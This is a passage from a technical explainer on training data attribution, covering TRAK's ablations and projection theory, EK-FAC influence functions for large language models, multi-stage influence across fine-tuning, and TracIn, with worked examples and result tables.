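Ignoring leverages does much more harm here than in most applications. They always add up to k, so their average is k/n, which is 2/3 in this example and 0.2 with k = 2,000 and 10,000 training images. But if most examples have leverages near the average, leaving out the denominator multiplies all scores by about the same number and hardly changes their order.

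### Averaging and thresholding

Because scores vary between training runs, the fourth step trains M networks and combines them as

τ(z)ᵢ = [average of φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ over the networks] × [average of 1 − pᵢ over the networks]

Each network trains on its own random subset, commonly half of the data. As with Feldman and Zhang's subset scores, this makes duplicated examples more likely to receive credit. Park and colleagues use every network to update the scores of all examples because this worked slightly better, although strictly a network can only contribute to the scores of examples it trained on.

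The fifth step, soft-thresholding, moves every score towards zero by a threshold λ and sets scores between −λ and λ to zero. With λ = 0.1, the scores in the example become 0, 0.078 and −0.122. Park and colleagues either choose the threshold that gives the highest LDS on the networks they have already trained or keep a fixed number of non-zero scores per query. They treat thresholding as optional because it helped on the two image tasks with many classes but not on the two tasks with only two classes.

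### Which parts do the work

Park and colleagues removed or restored parts of the formula one at a time on CIFAR-2, the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10.

| Variant | LDS |
|---|---|
| TRAK as described, without thresholding | 0.499 |
| Denominator restored | 0.499 |
| R restored | 0.403 |
| R and denominator restored | 0.430 |
| Averaging finished scores instead of the two factors | 0.416 |
| Without the factor 1 − pᵢ | 0.391 |
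| Without (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ | 0.056 |

TRAK's accuracy depends almost entirely on the inverse matrix. Including R lowers the LDS, which is odd because the derivation calls for it, and Park and colleagues don't explain why. The simplified formula is therefore based partly on trial and error on small image datasets, and it may not be the best version for language models.

The gradients also need to cover the whole network. With 100 models, using only the activations that feed the last layer cut the LDS from 0.413 to 0.120 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.589 to 0.195 on a language task.

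Increasing the projection dimension k raises the LDS up to a point, then lowers it. Park and colleagues suspect that projecting to fewer dimensions acts as regularisation, which would otherwise require a damping term. The best k grows with the number of networks, presumably because averaging over them removes some of the noise that a larger k adds.

Training the networks takes a large part of the compute, so Park and colleagues also looked for substitutes that need less. On CIFAR-10 with k = 4,000, the last checkpoints of 100 independent runs gave an LDS of 0.355. Taking 100 checkpoints from only five runs gave 0.329. Stopping training early lowered the LDS more. With k = 1,000, it was 0.308 after 25 epochs (passes through the data), 0.265 after ten and 0.100 after one.

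### The 2023 tests

The main tests used two image classifiers, ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and an early language model, BERT, on QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question. For each task, Park and colleagues drew 100 random halves of the training data, trained five models on each half and averaged their outputs. The times below are for one A100 GPU and include training the models.

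| Task | TRAK: models | Minutes | LDS | Datamodels: models | Minutes | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 20 | 0.271 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 |
| QNLI | 10 | 640 | 0.416 | 20,000 | 176,000 | 0.344 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 2,920 | 0.188 | 30,000 | 525,000 | 0.145 |

TRAK used 125 to 275 times less compute in these comparisons and scored higher. Datamodels can still overtake it with more training runs, so the table shows that TRAK has a better trade-off between compute and accuracy, not a higher maximum accuracy.

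The earlier gradient methods did far worse than TRAK. TracIn, which adds up gradient comparisons from several checkpoints, scored between 0.008 and 0.077 on these tasks, and influence functions scored between 0.037 and 0.114. But the influence functions covered only the last layer, because the algorithm for inverting the Hessian diverged or ran out of memory on more layers. When TRAK was also restricted to the last layer, it did about as well as influence functions on QNLI. So TRAK's lead is weak evidence that it would outperform influence functions that cover a whole network.

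In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured how much noise remained in these tests. They trained 40 models on each of 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, following the 2023 set-up. For the median query, the variance between runs on the same half was 3.43 times the variance between halves. With five models per half, even perfect predictions would have a correlation of only about 0.77 with the measured outputs. Dividing by that ceiling raises TRAK's correlation from 0.355 to about 0.46. On QNLI, the variance ratio was only 0.19, which puts the ceiling at 0.98, so noise explains almost none of the gap between TRAK's correlation and a perfect one.

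Park and colleagues also tested the effect of removing small sets of high-scoring examples. They trained CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, and removed the 400 training pairs (less than 0.5% of the data) with the highest TRAK scores for a given image and its caption. After retraining, the normalised similarity between the image and its caption fell by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours in CLIP's representation lowered it by 0.11. On CIFAR-10, TRAK scores computed from 100 models were about as good as datamodels computed from 50,000 models at finding small sets of training images whose removal makes a classifier mislabel a test image.

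The largest language model Park and colleagues used in their 2023 work was a 300-million-parameter mT5, which they fine-tuned to fill in missing names in encyclopedia text. On a fact-tracing task, they ran TRAK with ten models and k = 4,000, and BM25 found more of the documents stating each fact than TRAK did.

### What changes for a language model

Developers rarely pretrain a large language model more than once, so M, the number of models TRAK averages over, is usually 1. On CIFAR-2, TRAK's LDS was 0.096 with one model, 0.203 with five and about 0.5 with a hundred. Single-model scores are also noisy. Vary and colleagues needed five sets of single-model TRAK scores to predict the accuracy of larger ensembles on CIFAR-10, but only two sets for the other methods.

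A developer with only one model could use many checkpoints from its training run, but Park and colleagues used at least five independent runs in that experiment, so their 0.329 doesn't show that this would work. The developer also can't average over random subsets, which was TRAK's main way of handling duplicates, or tune the threshold on models trained on different data.

Some of this loss may not matter to someone auditing a particular model, because the LDS tests compared scores with outputs averaged over several runs. A single-model score could explain its own model better than its LDS of 0.096 suggests, but the 2023 tests did not measure that. Fine-tuning is a more favourable case, because a developer often has enough compute to repeat it on several subsets.

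A text example also involves many predictions, and each token has its own probability pₜ and log-odds fₜ. For mT5, Park and colleagues added up the log-odds of the missing tokens. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes a version for ordinary next-token models that takes the average, and credits it to earlier work. Vary and colleagues used the sum when they fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. The sum and the average differ only by a constant factor when passages are the same length, but the sum tends to give longer documents larger gradients.

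Neither version keeps the exact link to logistic regression. Suppose one passage has two tokens with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, and another has two tokens at 0.5. The log-odds add up to zero in both, but the first passage has a loss of 4.62 and the second a loss of 1.39. The loss is no longer a function of f, so there is no single correct value for the factor 1 − p. The exact loss gradient is a sum over tokens, in which each token's gradient has its own factor 1 − pₜ:

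−∇L = Σₜ (1 − pₜ) ∇fₜ

An exact reduction would treat every token as a separate row of the regression. For the 1.38-billion-parameter model used to test STRIDE, this would produce 18.2 billion rows instead of 11.4 million. Chang and colleagues later avoided the problem by using the gradient of the ordinary loss in their fact-tracing score.

### How large are the errors?

TRAK's accuracy depends on three approximations: the linearised network, the Newton step and the projection. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) works out how large an error each one causes. It compares a query identical to the training example with one statistically independent of it. Removing the example should have a large effect on the first query and a small effect on the second.

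In the table, B is the length of the vector of true parameters, which are the parameters of the model assumed to have generated the data. The entries show how each quantity grows, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors.

| Quantity | Query identical to the example | Query independent of the example |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of removal | B²/n | B/n |
| Error from linearising | B²/n | B/n |
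| Error from the Newton step | B²/n^1.5 | B/n^1.5 |
| Score after projection | (B²/n) × (k/d) | (B/n) × √(k/d) |

The Newton step adds little error, since its error shrinks faster than the effect itself as n grows. Linearising, however, adds an error as large as the effect being estimated, so neither the sizes of the scores nor their exact ranking can be trusted. Even so, an identical example scores about B times as high as an independent one, and B is large in the models the theory is meant to describe.

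Projection reduces this gap. A random projection keeps a fraction k/d of the score when the query and the example are identical, because the score then behaves like a squared length. When they are independent, the score is a sum of positive and negative terms that mostly cancel, and the projection keeps a larger fraction, √(k/d). The ratio between the two scores therefore falls from B to B√(k/d). With B = 20 and d = 10,000, the ratio is 20 before projection, 10 at k = 2,500 and 1 at k = 25, at which point the influential example no longer stands out. For it to stand out, k has to be much larger than d/B².

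Tong and colleagues checked this on a simulated three-class problem with 200 parameters. They divided the 5th percentile of the absolute effects for identical pairs by the 95th percentile for independent pairs, so a value above 1 means the two groups barely overlap.

| Stage | Ratio |
|---|---|
| True effects | 1.66 |
| After linearising | 1.49 |
| After the Newton step | 1.49 |
| Projection to 150 dimensions | 1.42 |
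| Projection to 100 | 1.11 |
| Projection to 50 | 0.89 |
| Projection to 20 | 0.42 |

Linearising also inflated the effects. For identical pairs, the 5th percentile rose from 0.11 to 0.18. An experiment on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern across the three approximations.

When finished scores are averaged over M networks with independent projections, only Mk, rather than k, must be much larger than d/B². This is consistent with the large gains that Park and colleagues saw from using more networks. TRAK instead averages the two factors separately, which adds a bias that more networks don't remove. According to the theory, this bias distorts the sizes of the scores but still leaves a gap between influential and irrelevant examples. In the 2023 ablation, averaging the factors separately gave a higher LDS than averaging finished scores.

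Tong and colleagues prove their main results for models with fewer parameters than training examples (d < n). They also assume a single minimum, a strongly convex loss and similar curvature in all directions. Linear models and networks with one hidden layer can satisfy these conditions, but large language models generally do not. For example, the largest model in STRIDE's tests has about 120 parameters per training example. Tong and colleagues only sketch an extension to d > n, which adds a damping term. Their proofs also use the full formula, with R and the denominator, rather than the version Park and colleagues run.

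A query identical to the training example is also an easy case. When the two are only partly correlated, the influence shrinks in proportion to the correlation. A document that states a fact in the query's own words may therefore stand out from hundreds of loosely related ones.

In *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) study projection in models with more parameters than training examples. They point out that the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma doesn't justify TRAK's projection, because it only guarantees that inner products are approximately preserved, and TRAK inverts a matrix after projecting it. Without damping, projection preserves every influence score between training examples only if the projection dimension k is at least the rank of the curvature matrix, which is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves. In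 a large network, this rank is typically about n, the number of training examples. If k is smaller than the rank, no guarantee on the relative error can hold for all pairs of examples.

Park and colleagues stayed far below this limit, using k = 20,000 for 50,000 images on CIFAR-10, k = 4,000 for 50,000 examples on QNLI, and k = 15,000 for about 1.3 million images on ImageNet. Their scores still predicted the results of retraining to some extent, so a projection can be useful without reproducing the unprojected influence function. For a pretraining corpus with hundreds of millions of documents, k ≥ n is infeasible.

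Adding a damping term λ lowers the requirement. The projection then needs to be large compared only with the effective dimension,

d_λ = Σⱼ λⱼ/(λⱼ + λ)

where the λⱼ are the curvatures in the different directions. A direction with curvature far above λ counts as nearly one, and a direction far below λ counts as nearly zero. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, which used 5,000 training images and networks up to the size of ResNet-9, a k of 10 to 100 times d_λ was enough to get close to the best attainable LDS. More damping makes the projection more faithful, but it also erases curvature that the scores need, and the LDS was usually highest at an intermediate λ. They recommend choosing λ first, by testing the scores with a large k, and only then reducing k.

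## How did Grosse et al. (2023) compute influence in a 52-billion-parameter model?

TRAK keeps the curvature matrix manageable by shrinking every gradient to a few thousand numbers. Grosse and colleagues instead kept the gradients at full size and compressed the matrix. They studied four of Anthropic's language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest models previously analysed with influence functions had about 300 million parameters.

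Their score is the influence function with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian:

score(z_m, z_q) = ∇L(z_q, θˢ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θˢ)

Here θˢ is the parameters when training stopped, which need not be a minimum. Multiplying a vector by the inverse matrix and computing a gradient for every training sequence both require a lot of computation. Grosse and colleagues multiply the inverse by the query's gradient rather than by each training gradient, because they have a few dozen queries but millions of training sequences.

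### What the scores approximate

This formula approximates the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) of Bae and colleagues, rather than the effect of retraining. The PBRF gives the parameters θ that minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) + ε L(z_m, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The middle term is the nudge, which gives the example z_m a little extra weight ε. The last term penalises moving the weights away from θˢ. The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at the new outputs y lies above a straight-line approximation made at the old outputs yˢ:

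Dᵢ = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(yˢ) − ∇Lᵢ(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ)

For a language model's cross-entropy loss, the actual next tokens cancel out of this expression, leaving the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the new predicted probabilities differ from the old ones. The first term therefore keeps the model close to its own earlier predictions, including the wrong ones, rather than fitting it to the data.

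When ε is zero, θˢ minimises the whole objective, because the first and last terms are both zero there. This removes the need for training to have reached a minimum. The second derivative of the first term at θˢ is exactly G, so implicit differentiation gives

dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θˢ)

The damped Gauss-Newton matrix is exact for the PBRF but only an approximation for the classical influence function, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) also points out.

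The one-parameter network from earlier, with output θ² and target 1, shows the difference. Training stopped at θ = 0.5, where the gradient of the loss is −0.75. With the true second derivative of −0.5, the classical formula predicts that extra weight on this example moves θ at a rate of −1.5, away from the target. Replacing the second derivative with G = 1, without damping, gives a rate of +0.75, towards the target. For ε = 0.1, this rate predicts θ = 0.575, while minimising the PBRF objective exactly gives 0.564. For ε = 1, it predicts 1.25, while the exact answer is 0.79, so the approximation is only accurate for small changes in weight.

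Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with three kinds of ground truth for networks trained on handwritten digits. They removed 20 training images, one at a time, and measured the change in test loss. The table gives rank correlations with the estimates.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Continuing from θˢ | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
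| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals, correlations between about -0.45 and 0.45 can easily arise by chance. The estimates therefore show no detectable relationship with the effects of retraining from scratch, but they rank effects on the PBRF well. In a small transformer language model, unfinished training contributed most to the gap between influence estimates and retraining.

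The PBRF covers only small changes to a trained model's parameters, so Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss changes that require several parts of a network to develop together, such as the formation of a new circuit during training. They tested how well their scores match the PBRF, but did not test how accurately it reflects the effects of training data that they ultimately wanted to understand.

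### The older solver

Koh and Liang avoided storing the curvature matrix by using an iterative method called LiSSA (linear-time stochastic second-order algorithm). To multiply a query's gradient v by the inverse matrix, LiSSA starts with r₀ = v and repeats

rⱼ = v + rⱼ₋₁ − α(G̃ + λI) rⱼ₋₁

G̃ is an estimate of G from a small batch of data, and α is a step size. After enough steps, α times r is close to the answer. Each step needs only the product of G̃ and a vector, which a program can compute without building the matrix. Computing this product takes at least as much computation as a gradient.

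This procedure can take thousands of steps, because the step size α has to be small enough for the direction with the steepest curvature, or the estimate grows without limit. If the steepest curvature is 100, α can be at most about 0.01. Along a direction with curvature 0.1, each step then removes only 0.1% of the remaining error, so getting within 1% of the answer takes about 4,600 steps. The procedure has to run again for every query.

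Stopping early has the same effect as extra damping because it understates movement along the directions of lowest curvature. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that these directions are essential for good scores.

### Building EK-FAC

EK-FAC replaces the iterations with an approximation of G that is easy to invert. It extends K-FAC, a method that James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training.

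The method starts from the fact that, for a language model, G equals the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of tokens sampled from the model's own predictions. Using the actual next tokens instead would give a different matrix with worse properties. Sampling also adds some randomness. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that repeated EK-FAC runs with the same settings sometimes gave different results, probably because of this randomness.

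The first approximation treats the layers as independent. It sets to zero every entry of G that links a weight in one layer to a weight in another, which leaves one smaller matrix per layer. Inverting the approximate G then only requires inverting each of these matrices separately.

Each block is still far too large, so K-FAC uses the structure of a layer. Suppose a layer multiplies an input vector a, its activations, by a weight matrix W to produce an output vector. Let δ be the gradient with respect to that output. The gradient for the weight in row i and column j of W is then δᵢaⱼ, and the entry of G linking it to the weight in row k and column l is

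average of (δᵢ δₖ aⱼ aₗ) ≈ (average of δᵢ δₖ) × (average of aⱼ aₗ)

The right-hand side assumes that activations and output gradients are independent. The averages of aⱼaₗ form a matrix A, and the averages of δᵢδₖ form a matrix S. Both are covariance matrices computed without subtracting the means. The block becomes the Kronecker product A ⊗ S, which contains every product of an entry of A and an entry of S. Inverting it requires inverting only the two small matrices. If V is the query's gradient for this layer, arranged in the same shape as W, multiplying it by the inverse gives S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

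Independence can be a poor assumption. Suppose a layer has a single weight. On half of the tokens a = 3 and δ = ±1, and on the other half a = 1 and δ = ±3. The true curvature is the average of a²δ², which is 9. K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of δ² and gets 5 × 5 = 25. Without damping, this overestimate would make the weight's contribution to every score almost three times too small.

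EK-FAC corrects this by measuring the curvature along each of K-FAC's directions. An eigendecomposition rewrites a matrix as a set of perpendicular directions, each with a number called an eigenvalue. K-FAC's directions for the layer are all the combinations of one direction from A and one from S, and its curvature along each combination is the product of the two eigenvalues. EK-FAC replaces each product with the average squared gradient along that combination, which it measures in another pass through a sample of data. In the single-weight example, this gives the correct value of 9.

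Measuring the curvatures also accounts for dependence between the tokens in a sequence. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum over all T tokens. The sum's average square would be T times that of one token if the terms were independent with an average of zero, and T² times if they were identical. For sequences of 512 tokens, these differ by a factor of 512, and the correct multiple probably varies from one direction to another. Grosse and colleagues computed A and S as if the tokens were independent, but measured the curvatures using the full sums.

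Damping is then simple, because adding λI to the matrix adds λ to every curvature. Let Q_A and Q_S hold the directions of A and S, and let Λ hold the measured curvatures, arranged in the shape of W. The result for the layer is

Q_S [ (Q_Sᵀ V Q_A) ÷ (Λ + λ) ] Q_Aᵀ

where ÷ divides entry by entry. In words, the program rotates the query's gradient into the new directions, divides by the damped curvatures and rotates back. Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the layer's average curvature.

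Take a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, and ignore its bias terms.

| Item | Numbers to store |
|---|---|
| The layer's weights | 67 million |
| Full curvature block | 4.5 quadrillion |
| EK-FAC: directions of A (4,096 × 4,096) | 17 million |
| EK-FAC: directions of S (16,384 × 16,384) | 268 million |
| EK-FAC: measured curvatures | 67 million |
| EK-FAC in total | 352 million |

At two bytes per number, the full block would take about 9,000 terabytes, while EK-FAC takes 0.7 gigabytes, which is still 5.25 times as much as the weights. For the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues saved memory by splitting A and S into two blocks each and ignoring the links between blocks. In this example, that would reduce the total to about 210 million numbers. When they tried the same split on the 810-million-parameter model, the scores changed only slightly.

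They also computed influence only through the weights of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. They treated the embeddings and the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed. MLPs contain most of a transformer's parameters, and earlier work had located factual knowledge in them, but the scores omit any influence through the attention weights.

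Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) provide some independent evidence about which of these approximations matter. In *Better Hessians Matter*, they trained small networks on 1,617 images of digits and found that more accurate curvature matrices consistently gave better influence scores. Most of K-FAC's error came from its curvature values, which EK-FAC corrects. EK-FAC can't correct K-FAC's directions, so it still misses any curvature that links one direction to another. Hong and colleagues only tested networks that are tiny compared with a language model.

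More computation reduces LiSSA's error but not EK-FAC's. Wang and colleagues combined the two in ASTRA, which uses EK-FAC to rescale each step of a LiSSA-like solver. The rescaling makes the curvature more even across directions, so a few hundred steps are enough. On a convolutional image network, ASTRA reached an LDS of 0.6 when averaged over several training runs, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. A modest score from EK-FAC can therefore reflect its approximation of the inverse as well as the limits of influence functions.

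### A gradient for every sequence

With EK-FAC, the inverse takes little compute once the directions and curvatures have been computed. But each candidate sequence still needs its own gradient, and calculating gradients for the entire pretraining corpus takes as much compute as pretraining. Repeating that for each query would be infeasible.

One solution is to discard most of the corpus before computing any gradients. Grosse and colleagues ranked sequences by their word overlap with the query, using a variant of BM25, a standard text search formula that gives more weight to rare words. Their variant only checks whether a token occurs in a sequence, so the score is a sum of one weight per shared token:

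weight = log((C − c + 0.5)/(c + 0.5) + 1)

C is the number of documents in the corpus, and c is the number that contain the token. In a corpus of a million documents, a token in 100 of them gets a weight of 9.2, and a token in half of them gets 0.7. Grosse and colleagues kept the 10,000 highest-ranked sequences for each query and computed influence only for those.

This filter biases the results. It removes training sequences that share ideas but not vocabulary with the query, so their influence is never computed, even if they influenced the model. If two queries have different influential sequences, the difference may come from the filter rather than the model.

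The alternative is to search unfiltered data but share the work between queries. The gradient of a training sequence is the same for every query, so it can be computed once and used for hundreds of queries, provided that all the query gradients fit in memory. Only a handful would fit at full size, so Grosse and colleagues multiplied each layer's query gradient by the inverse and stored the result as a rank-32 approximation, the product of a matrix with 32 columns and a matrix with 32 rows. For the layer described above, this takes 32 × (4,096 + 16,384), or about 655,000 numbers, roughly a hundredth of the original 67 million. The approximation changed the scores very little.

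They scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens in this way. At six operations per parameter per token, that takes about 1,100 GPU-hours for the largest model on the H100 assumed earlier, ignoring the time spent comparing gradients. Shared between 100 queries, this is 11 GPU-hours per query. Scoring 10,000 filtered sequences would take about one GPU-hour per query, so batching takes about ten times as much GPU time per query but covers a thousand times as many sequences.

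Ten million sequences are only a fraction of the pretraining corpus. To judge whether this was enough, Grosse and colleagues extrapolated from the distribution of scores. They estimated that, for most queries, a random sample of about 5 million sequences would contain ten at least as influential as the filter's top ten. Matching the filter is a weak test, since it misses many kinds of influence. They think more influential sequences probably remained in the data they didn't search.

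### Dividing a score between layers and tokens

Because EK-FAC treats layers as independent, an influence score is a sum with one term per layer. The gradient of a training sequence is also a sum over its tokens, so the score can be divided further into one term for each layer and token. Researchers can use these terms to see which phrase in a long passage accounts for its influence, and in which layers that influence acts.

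Each token score belongs to the position where the model makes a prediction, so if learning to predict "George" matters, the highlighted token is the word before it. Attention also moves information between positions, so a model might collect the meaning of a sentence at a punctuation mark. Grosse and colleagues found it hard to learn anything from the sign of a single token's score.

They therefore also measured more directly the effect of erasing a token as a prediction target. They multiplied the query's gradient by the inverse matrix, moved the model's parameters slightly in the resulting direction, and recorded how much the log-probability of each token in the training sequence changed. This takes only one extra forward pass for the whole sequence. For the completion "hydrogen and oxygen" after "Water is composed of", the simple method highlighted the word "of" in the top training sequence.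 Erasing targets highlighted "hydrogen", and a similar calculation for input tokens highlighted "water".

Grosse and colleagues also used token scores to choose which results to present. Sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens often looked irrelevant to the query, so they marked these as spurious and usually showed the highest-ranked sequence that remained. To measure this concentration, they divided the square root of the sum of squared token scores by the sum of the scores' absolute values. The result is 1 if one token has all the influence, 0.71 if two tokens share it equally and 0.58 if three do, and they counted anything above two-thirds as spurious. They don't know whether the excluded sequences are errors of the algorithm or real influences that people find hard to interpret. The published examples may therefore make the method look more reliable than the raw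 rankings would.

### How they checked the scores

Grosse and colleagues tested these scores by minimising the PBRF objective directly and checking whether the scores predicted the result. They did not retrain a model, because retraining would have required too much compute and the scores do not approximate its effect.

Grosse et al. first tested EK-FAC on small networks trained on two regression tasks and three image datasets. For each of ten test points, they computed the influence of 500 randomly chosen training points and correlated it with the PBRF. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA on every task, and both did better than a plain dot product of the training and test gradients. EK-FAC was also orders of magnitude faster when there were several test points, because LiSSA has to start again for each one.

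The same ordering held for the 810-million-parameter language model on five queries. The objective is difficult to minimise at that size, so the ground truth was the result of many optimisation steps rather than an exact minimum. The sequences that EK-FAC ranked highest shared words with the query, while those with the largest gradient products had no noticeable relationship to it.

These tests support replacing LiSSA with EK-FAC, but they don't directly cover how Grosse and colleagues used it. The researchers didn't compare EK-FAC's estimates with the PBRF for the three larger models. The tests also measured agreement over random training points, whereas the main results concern the few highest scores among millions, where overestimated scores are most likely to appear.

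Kronfluence, the method's official software, came out in July 2024, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) still uses it for language models.

### From pretraining data to a fine-tuned model

Many of the queries came from conversations with an AI assistant that Anthropic had fine-tuned after pretraining, but Grosse and colleagues computed influence on pretrained models, all smaller than the assistant's model. Their scores can help explain why a response was available to the model before fine-tuning, but not why the assistant gave it instead of another. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes fine-tuning as an even more exciting subject for the method, since the company relies on it to align its models.

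Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, extended the calculation to cover both stages. They assume that the fine-tuned parameters θ_ft minimise the fine-tuning loss plus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters θ_pt:

L_ft(θ) + (α/2) ‖θ − θ_pt‖²

If a pretraining example gets a little more weight, θ_pt shifts, and the penalty pulls θ_ft along with it. Setting the gradient of this objective to zero and differentiating gives

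(H_ft + αI) dθ_ft/dε = α dθ_pt/dε

where H_ft is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. The shift in θ_pt follows from the ordinary influence function. Substituting it and dropping the constant α gives the multi-stage score:

∇L(z_q, θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ_pt)

Bao and colleagues replace both Hessians with damped EK-FAC approximations, one computed on pretraining data and the other on fine-tuning data. Along a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature c, a fraction α/(c + α) of the pretraining shift remains after fine-tuning. With α = 0.0001, half of the shift remains where c is also 0.0001, but about 1% remains where c is 0.01. Pretraining examples can therefore influence the final model mainly along directions where the fine-tuning loss has little curvature.

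Real fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. To justify the assumption, Bao and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning had moved the weights of two public models and found it was at most 8% of the weights' overall size. This makes the assumption more plausible, but it doesn't show that a change in pretraining would affect the fine-tuned model as the formula predicts.

They tested the speed and accuracy of EK-FAC separately, on a transformer with about 1.6 million parameters and a single stage of training. They used the results of conjugate gradient, another iterative solver for the same inverse, as ground truth. For each of ten queries, they scored 500 training sequences. The table shows the average rank correlation with conjugate gradient, the one-off preparation time and the time per query.

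| Method | Correlation | Preparation | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient | – | none | 914 seconds |
| EK-FAC | 0.612 | 1.17 hours | 3.6 seconds |
| EK-FAC, MLP weights only | 0.523 | 1.14 hours | 2.6 seconds |
| LiSSA | 0.518 | none | 1.25 hours |
| Gradient product | 0.219 | none | 5.8 seconds |
| TRAK, ten models | 0.013 | 18.6 hours | 0.05 seconds |

At these speeds, EK-FAC takes less total time than conjugate gradient for five or more queries. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. LiSSA and conjugate gradient solve the same equations, so their results would have a correlation close to 1 if both had converged. The correlation was 0.518, so at least one had not converged, and the ground truth may be inaccurate. TRAK's near-zero score is weak evidence of how well it predicts the effects of retraining, because TRAK averages over models trained on different subsets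 and measures a different output.

Leaving out the attention weights, as Grosse and colleagues did, lowered the correlation from 0.612 to 0.523, a relative fall of 14.5%. Bao and colleagues conclude from this that attention contributes only 14.5% of total influence, but a fall in correlation doesn't measure a share of influence. The drop does suggest that scores based only on MLP weights lose some information.

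They then tested the multi-stage score on BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters, by asking it factual questions and checking how highly each method ranked sentences that state the answer. With little damping, the multi-stage score did better than both BM25 and an influence function computed on the fine-tuned model alone. With heavy damping, both influence functions did about as well as a plain gradient product. The candidates for each question were the correct sentences, BM25's top 100 results and 200 others. Ranking these candidates is about as hard for BM25 as searching the full collection, but it is easier for the other methods because most of the sentences they might wrongly have ranked first are left out.

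The largest model Bao and colleagues examined was dolly-v2-3b, with 3 billion parameters. When asked where fortune cookies originated, it answered China. The Wikipedia article with the highest multi-stage score explains that the cookies are not a Chinese tradition and that bakers in Kyoto made something very similar in the 19th century. The article is on the right topic, but that may be largely because they had already narrowed the candidates to texts similar in meaning to the query.

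## What is gained by following the training run itself?

TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions compute their scores at a model's final parameters, so two training runs that ended at the same parameters would get the same scores, even if an example came first in one run and last in the other. The scores would also be the same if one run used plain gradient descent and the other used Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter.

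The order of the training examples alone can matter a lot. The one-number model from earlier has training points 1, 2 and 6 and loss ½(θ − x)². If it starts at θ = 0 and trains for one pass with a learning rate of 0.5, each step moves θ halfway to the next point.

| Order of the data | Final θ | Change in θ if training skips the 6 | Influence function's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 6 | 3.625 | −2.375 | −0.79 |
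| 6, 2, 1 | 1.75 | −0.75 | −1.42 |

The 6 has three times as much effect when it comes last. The influence function predicts a larger effect when the 6 comes first, because the final θ is then further from 6.

### TracIn

TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), gives an example credit for the fall in the query's loss during the steps that used it. If each step uses a single example, the credits of all examples add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss over training. Real training uses batches, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes the single-example assumption as unrealistic. Pruthi and colleagues therefore approximate each step's effect with a straight line, which lets them divide it among the b examples in the batch:

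score(z_m, z_q) = sum over steps t that used z_m of (ηₜ/b) ∇L(z_q, θₜ)ᵀ ∇L(z_m, θₜ)

Here ηₜ is the learning rate at step t. On a small digit classifier, the linear estimate of each step's effect had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in loss.

Computing this sum requires the parameters at every step. The practical version, TracInCP, uses a few saved checkpoints θ₁ to θ_k instead and assumes that training visits each example once between checkpoints:

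score(z_m, z_q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z_q, θᵢ)ᵀ ∇L(z_m, θᵢ)

The developer only has to save the checkpoints and learning rates, and doesn't have to invert a curvature matrix. But they do have to compute a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint. Pruthi and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily. Very early checkpoints are erratic, and after convergence the gradients are too small to add much.

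In a test on CIFAR-10, 10% of the training images were deliberately given wrong labels, and TracInCP ranked all the images by their influence on their own loss. The top 20% of its ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, while the top 20% of the ranking from influence functions contained less than half. Both methods used only the model's last layer.

Finding bad labels is different from predicting the effect of removing training examples, as the one-number model shows. The table uses the order 1, 2, 6 and the query point 5.

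| Training point | TracIn score | Rise in the query's loss if training skips the point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 3.38 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 8.91 | 6.09 |

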